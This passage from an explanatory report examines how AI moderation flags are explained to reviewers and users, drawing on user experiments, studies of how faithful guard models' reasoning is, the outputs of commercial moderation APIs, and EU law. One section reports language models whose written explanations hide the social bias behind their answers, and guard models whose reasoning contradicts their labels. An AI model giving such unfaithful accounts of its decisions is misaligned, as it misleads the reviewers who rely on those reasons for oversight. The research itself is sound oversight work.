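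Neither display significantly improved accuracy over no help. The paper reports that highlights did better than rewrites, but the averages, 47.6% and 46.5%, are too close to fit the reported effect size. The displays differed more clearly in how they affected people's views. Participants who saw rewrites ended up agreeing more with anti-Asian stereotypes than those without help. One rewrite removed only the hashtag "#ChineseVirus" and kept an insult to Chinese people, and the classifier classified the result as acceptable.

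Highlights made the task less distressing. On a scale from 6 to 30, negative feelings rose by an average of 1.7 points during the task with highlights and 3.4 points without them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that highlights let people look at the worst words without taking in the whole tweet. That may be good for a moderator's health, but it can also lead people to overlook toxic content outside the highlighted words, as Carton and colleagues suspected in their experiment.

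### One answer or several

The persuasive explanations in these experiments all support a single verdict. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested an alternative on 450 ordinary users, not reviewers, who reported illegal content on a mock social network. EU law requires users to give reasons for such reports. Each participant saw twelve posts, two of them illegal under German criminal law, and had to pick the legal provision that an illegal post violated.

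A third of the participants had no AI help, a third saw one highlighted provision with a short rationale, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. For everyone with help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

When the AI was wrong, people with the single suggestion chose the correct provision 46.0% of the time, and people with arguments for and against chose it 74.0% of the time. When the AI was right, the figures were 86.7% and 82.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. If we take all four numbers at face value, the single suggestion leads to more correct choices only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. When the AI was right, people with the single suggestion were also faster, taking a median of 204 seconds compared with 236.

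Suggestions that were wrong but close to correct, such as the law on incitement for a case of hate speech, did the most harm. The arguments also helped most with these suggestions. They helped less when the suggestion had nothing to do with the post, because people rejected those suggestions more often anyway.

Two trained coders found no reliable difference between the three groups in the quality of the reasons participants had to write for reporting a post. When the AI suggested too broad a provision, participants given arguments asked for the content to be removed in 91.7% of cases, compared with 81.5% for those given the single suggestion, though this difference could be due to chance.

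The interface highlighted an answer and gave a rationale for it, so we can't tell which of the two misled people. The main accuracy tests also compare the two kinds of help with each other, not with unaided reporting. Every post behind these figures was illegal, so we can't learn from the experiment whether arguments help people recognise a harmless post that an AI has flagged.

#### Evidence without a verdict

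In a series of experiments at Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*) tested different parts of an explanation. They asked raters to check whether sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups of about 72 raters saw different parts of this output.

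The most relevant results are for the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, which correspond to borderline posts. The assistant was right about 60.5% of these. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict were 84% to 86% accurate when it was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. A verdict with a confidence score also caused overreliance. A verdict alone lowered accuracy when the assistant was wrong too, but not by a statistically significant amount.

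Only one display helped when the assistant was right without hurting when it was wrong. It showed the search results and quotations and left out the reasoning and the verdict. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the assistant had judged correctly. On the others, it went from 61.5% to 64.0%, a difference that could be chance.

Jain and colleagues also showed some raters two full explanations, one for why the sentence was accurate and one for why it was not. This avoided overreliance but had no benefit, perhaps because raters ignored both explanations. The result fits the finding that paired explanations did not change people's ratings of tweets. Arguments on both sides may keep people from being misled by a wrong verdict without giving them any new information.

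In a later round, when raters from the same pool had more practice, evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the full explanation with its verdict and confidence score now made them significantly less accurate than no help did. Unaided raters were right 82.7% of the time on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. Moderators do the same job every day, so they probably resemble the practised raters more than the new ones.

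In fact-checking, unlike in moderation, the evidence is outside the text. For a flagged post, the closest equivalents of that evidence might be the conversation around it or the meaning of a coded term. Nobody seems to have compared these with highlighted words in an experiment.

### Whether written reasons are faithful

A guard model that writes out its reasoning could supply a policy-based reason with every flag. A reviewer can check that reason against the post and the policy. If it holds up, it is a good reason to remove the post, even if the model flagged it because of something else. But an unfaithful reason could hide a bias, and it wouldn't help the reviewer predict which other posts the model will flag.

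The best recent evidence on faithfulness comes from Mayne and colleagues, who tested whether the explanations of 18 language models help other models predict their answers. If *A* is the share of correct predictions, with or without the explanations, the score is

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain, the share of wrong predictions that the explanations correct. For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the explanations removed a quarter of the errors. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained information about how the models decide.

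However, other models could supply much of that information. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the replacement was about nine tenths as useful. The model's own explanation scored 1.7 to 4.3 NSG points higher, depending on the model family. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a sensible account of the case, which any capable model can write, and only a little from information the model has about itself.

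The explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas, with an average score of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diagnosing diabetes. Judging whether a post is hateful is arguably closer to the dilemmas than to the diagnosis. But the study didn't test guard models, and most of its questions were short profiles of patients, employees or customers.

Researchers disagree about whether written reasons are especially likely to hide prejudice. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) reports cases where language models' explanations concealed the influence of social bias on their answers. If guard models do the same, one could flag a post because it mentions Muslims but give its rude tone as the reason. But when Mayne and colleagues had models predict people's incomes, changing a person's education or occupation made a badly misleading explanation more likely, while changing their race or sex didn't. They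 conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, and weren't covering up a bias.

People seem to get less out of these explanations than language models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without GPT-4's explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of 14 correct answers out of 700 that could easily be chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. A reviewer who reads a guard model's reasons might likewise feel much surer about how it works without understanding it much better.

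#### Reasons that contradict the verdict

A guard model's reasoning doesn't always match its label. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that identify a harm in their reasoning but label the text safe, and others that identify no harm but label it unsafe. A reviewer can catch the second kind of mistake by noticing that the reasoning doesn't support the flag. Text with the first kind of mistake isn't flagged, so it never reaches a reviewer.

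Their remedy reduced both kinds of contradiction. It trains a guard model on examples whose reasoning applies the policy correctly and leads to the right label, and it adjusts the model's internal activity to keep reasoning and decision connected. But another model wrote the reasoning in these examples after seeing the correct label, so the guard model learns from justifications of a known answer. And even if the guard model's reasons always agree with its verdict, a reviewer can't tell from that agreement whether the reasons produced the verdict.

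Some designs deliberately separate the decision from its explanation. The guard model in *RealGuard* (2026) reasons without generating text, which makes it faster, and a separately trained decoder writes an explanation on request. The paper acknowledges that explanations can help reviewers without being causally faithful, and that fluent ones can support incorrect decisions.

A platform can test written reasons in much the same way as highlighted words, by editing the text and calling the model once more. Suppose a guard model flags "immigrants are parasites" and cites a dehumanising comparison. If it also flags "immigrants are neighbours", the comparison wasn't necessary for the flag, and the model may be reacting to the word "immigrants" alone. If it doesn't, the result supports the cited reason, though a single edit can't rule out other explanations.

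## What deployed systems show reviewers and what the law asks of a reason

Reviewers can weigh the reasons for a flag only if the software gives them some. According to the providers' own documentation, the main products return quite different things:

| Product | Output for a flagged text | Closest thing to a reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | A flag, plus a yes or no and a score for each of 13 categories | The category |
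| Meta's Llama Guard 4 | "unsafe" and one or more category codes | The category |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard | A verdict under the developer's own policy | Written reasoning |
| Google's Perspective API | A score for each attribute, such as toxicity | Scores for parts of the comment, if the model can produce them |
| Amazon's SageMaker Clarify | SHAP values for a customer's own model | Weights for tokens, sentences or paragraphs |

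None of the four moderation products gives reviewers Shapley attributions, and no other moderation provider seems to either. SageMaker Clarify computes them, but it is a general tool for people who build models.

### Categories, scores and spans

OpenAI suggests using its category scores for logging, routing and human-review queues, and treating them as signals rather than automatic decisions to block. The service also reports whether the text, the image or both triggered a category. This is a limited form of attribution, and for a post without images the only possible answer is the text. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model and warns that policies based on the scores may need recalibrating, so a post rescored on appeal could get a different score.

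A category is also a more reliable guide for some harms than for others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports accuracy of 0.95 for sexual content, 0.79 for hate and 0.64 for threatening harassment, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may be biased against some demographic groups. To reduce this bias, its developers trained the model on sentences like "[subject] is selfish", where the subject was either a group of people or an object such as a black blanket.

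Llama Guard 4 gives a reviewer even less information. In Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the only reason given for an "unsafe" verdict is a category code, such as S10 for hate. Developers can rewrite the category descriptions, so the code can refer to the platform's own rules. For a score, Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* recommends using the probability of the first output token.

Perspective came closest to highlighting words. Google's interface definition lists a summary score for the whole comment and, on request, "span annotations", which score parts of the comment if the model can produce them. A span's score is not a share of the total. If the invented classifier from earlier scored each word of "I hate women" separately, "hate" would get 0.30 and "women" 0.20, and these scores would not show that the two words together bring the score to 0.92.

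Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026 and offers no help with moving to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. But Perspective's identity-attack score performed best among the conventional classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues tested on tweets, so some sites may have to switch to a less accurate tool.

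Reviewers can read gpt-oss-safeguard's argument for a flag, but relying on it to identify the exact rule is riskier. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model, when given several policies at once, got every label right for only 46.3% of texts. The test is strict, since one wrong label counts as a failure, and OpenAI's internal model scored only 52.2%. Still, a platform with many overlapping rules should expect some flags to cite the wrong one.

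### What it would take to add SHAP

*ClarifyTextConfig*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), lets a customer choose whether SHAP treats each token, sentence or paragraph as a unit. A platform that hosts its own toxicity model on AWS could pass the SHAP values on to its moderators. However, AWS's *Model Explainability* presents Clarify as a tool for modellers, developers and "other internal stakeholders", mainly for understanding and debugging models. According to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, Clarify closed to new customers on 30 July 2026 and will get no new features, though existing customers can keep using it.

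A website can compute SHAP for a commercial service without access to the model's internals by masking tokens and requesting new scores, as Hartmann and colleagues did. They made more than a million queries, and the two slowest services each took two weeks of continuous requests. At the 2024 rate limits they list, using 25 sampled orders for one 50-word post would take 49 seconds with OpenAI's service and about 20 minutes with Perspective. The 3,200 flagged tweets in the earlier example would take a month and a half with Perspective.

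Computing an attribution can also be expensive compared with the human review. Microsoft charged $0.40 per 1,000 calls, so an attribution from 25 orderings of the 50 words would cost about 49 cents. Tonneau and colleagues assume that reviewers cost $20 an hour, that each reviews 100 tweets an hour, and that three review each tweet, so the review costs 60 cents per tweet. Deleting each of the 50 words once to see which deletions clear the flag would cost two cents.

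### The conditions of review

People still make most of these decisions. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites X's 2024 transparency report, according to which 99.75% of more than two million removed hate posts required human moderators. The paper's own system covers the name of the targeted group and softens the insults until the moderator clicks to see them, which is almost the opposite of highlighting. In a test with 80 participants, accuracy stayed between 75% and 80% with and without the system, but the system did not measurably reduce fatigue or negative emotions.

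There are too few reviewers for the amount of hateful content. Five months after the day Tonneau and colleagues studied, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, including explicit calls for violence. The researchers simulated a review queue that puts high-scoring, widely shared tweets first. With the number of moderators X reported in 2023, this queue would have prevented only 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. Preventing 80% of that engagement in English would cost about $66 million, or 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. A display that saved 1.34 seconds per review, as the handwritten tags at Snapchat did, would cut that cost by roughly $2.5 million.

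Those reviewers would have to make hard distinctions. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, 38% were offensive but did not attack a protected group. Trained native speakers who sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral had a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.50.

The audit by Hartmann and colleagues shows that errors also depend on who is mentioned and who is speaking. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, only half of which were toxic. Of the wrong flags the researchers examined from OpenAI's service, 10% were reclaimed slurs, 7% were in a dialect and 6% were replies to hate speech. The word that raises the score in a reclaimed slur may be the same word that would raise it in an attack. The reviewer needs to know who wrote the post, which attributions to its words cannot show.

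The researchers had SHAP colours for every text they examined, and they still marked 9% to 17% of each service's wrong flags as "unsure". They used this label when they couldn't decide whether the text was hateful, when they needed more context, or when they couldn't tell why the service had made the mistake. Moderators with 36 seconds per post would presumably be unsure more often.

### Reasons for the person who wrote the post

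Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers all hosting services (services that store content for their users), including small ones. If a service removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms, it must normally send the user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons. The main exception is for deceptive bulk advertising. The Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to other services since 17 February 2024.

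The table compares the required contents with the attributions of 0.50 for "hate" and 0.40 for "women".

| Article 17 requires | Do the attributions supply it? |
|---|---|
| What the restriction is, and where relevant its territory and duration | No |
| The facts and circumstances relied on | Partly, if the software decided alone |
| Any use of automated means to detect the post or decide | No, but a sentence is enough |
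| The law or the term of service that the post broke | No |
| Why the post breaks it | No |
| How to seek redress | No |

The second row depends on who made the decision. If the classifier removed the post by itself, a faithful attribution describes part of the basis for the decision. If a moderator read the post and decided, the relevant facts are the ones the moderator relied on, and the classifier's weights explain only how the post got into the queue.

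A statement that satisfies Article 17 could be short and needs no numbers. It could tell the user that the platform removed "I hate women" everywhere and permanently because the post attacks people for their sex, which the platform's hate speech rule forbids. It would also say that software detected the post and a moderator made the decision, and explain how to complain. The difficult part is naming the correct rule. In the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, people also went wrong at this step when the AI misled them.

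Attributions could be more useful to someone whose post broke no rule. For the harmless post "Damn good Muslim bakery", an accurate attribution would put the whole score on "Muslim". The writer could quote this in a complaint as evidence that the mention of a religion triggered the flag. Article 17 requires statements to be precise enough for people to seek redress, which is an argument for disclosing the attribution if the classifier made the decision alone. But the Act doesn't mention word weights, and a platform has little reason to volunteer them.

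A guard model's raw reasoning is not a ready-made statement of reasons either. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* describes this reasoning as meant for developers and safety practitioners, not general users. UC San Diego, which offers the smaller version of the model to developers, tells them not to show the reasoning to users. If the model made up a rule, copying its reasoning into the statement would also give the user a false ground for the removal.

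It is less clear what an AI company owes a user when its guard model blocks their prompt. Article 17 applies only if the chatbot counts as a hosting service, which lawyers can dispute.

### Human involvement in complaints

The Act allows a platform to remove a post without human review. If the user complains, Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise the decision on the complaint, which the platform may not make solely by automated means. Online platforms must also accept complaints for at least six months, reverse unfounded decisions without undue delay, and give reasons for the outcome. Small companies are generally exempt from Article 20. Most newspaper comment sections are also exempt, because the Act doesn't treat a minor feature of a news site as an online platform.

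Adding SHAP colours to the score doesn't help the handling of a complaint meet this requirement, because the colours come from the same classifier and so are not independent evidence that the post broke a rule. If the reviewer upholds the removal because the red words look bad, the decision still rests largely on automated means, even though a person confirmed it. The user's explanation would be more useful, for instance that the post quoted an insult in order to object to it.

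Article 20 doesn't specify how much independent judgement is enough. A platform could test how independently its reviewers judge by checking how often they overturn flags it knows are wrong, with and without the colours.

### What would have changed the result

Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right that sounds closer to an attribution. Article 15 lets someone subject to certain automated decisions demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check.

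The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough. The Court suggested that telling the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result could be enough.

A list of Shapley values does poorly by that last standard. It can't distinguish "Idiot! Moron!" from "Drop dead", though deleting one word removes the flag only from the second post. For "I hate women", the company could instead explain in plain terms that without "women", the post would have scored 0.30, below the flagging threshold of 0.5.

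A faithful attribution shows which words the classifier used, so it could form part of the explanation. The requirement to describe what was *actually* applied also counts against a fluent rationale that a language model wrote afterwards. Users cannot easily verify either kind of explanation, and the attack experiments showed that a company could manipulate an attribution. If the company withholds information as a trade secret, the Court requires it to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

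It is unclear how often this right covers moderation. It applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Losing an account that provides someone's income is much more likely to count as such an effect than losing one comment. A human reviewer's involvement may also take a decision outside the rule, though perhaps not always. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (C-634/21), the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself where a lender "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a platform whose reviewers almost always follow the classifier might still owe an explanation.

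### The AI Act and the reviewer

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers only systems in the high-risk areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and border control. Ordinary content moderation is not on the list, so the article does not cover a classifier that a social network uses to remove posts. Under the 2024 text, the article applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for Annex III systems.

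The same toxicity model could fall under Article 86 if an employer used it on staff, because Annex III includes systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. If a company scans its staff chat for abuse and disciplines someone because of a flag, that person may have a right to an explanation. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so the GDPR could apply instead.

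People who review flags at that company also have a stronger claim to help than social media moderators do. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, avoid relying on it too much, and override it. It mentions interpretation tools, which could include SHAP, but doesn't prescribe a particular one. For ordinary moderation, neither Article 17 nor Article 20 of the Digital Services Act entitles the reviewer to an explanation of the classifier's score. The platform decides what its reviewers see, and it can choose a display based on whether it helps them reach correct decisions.
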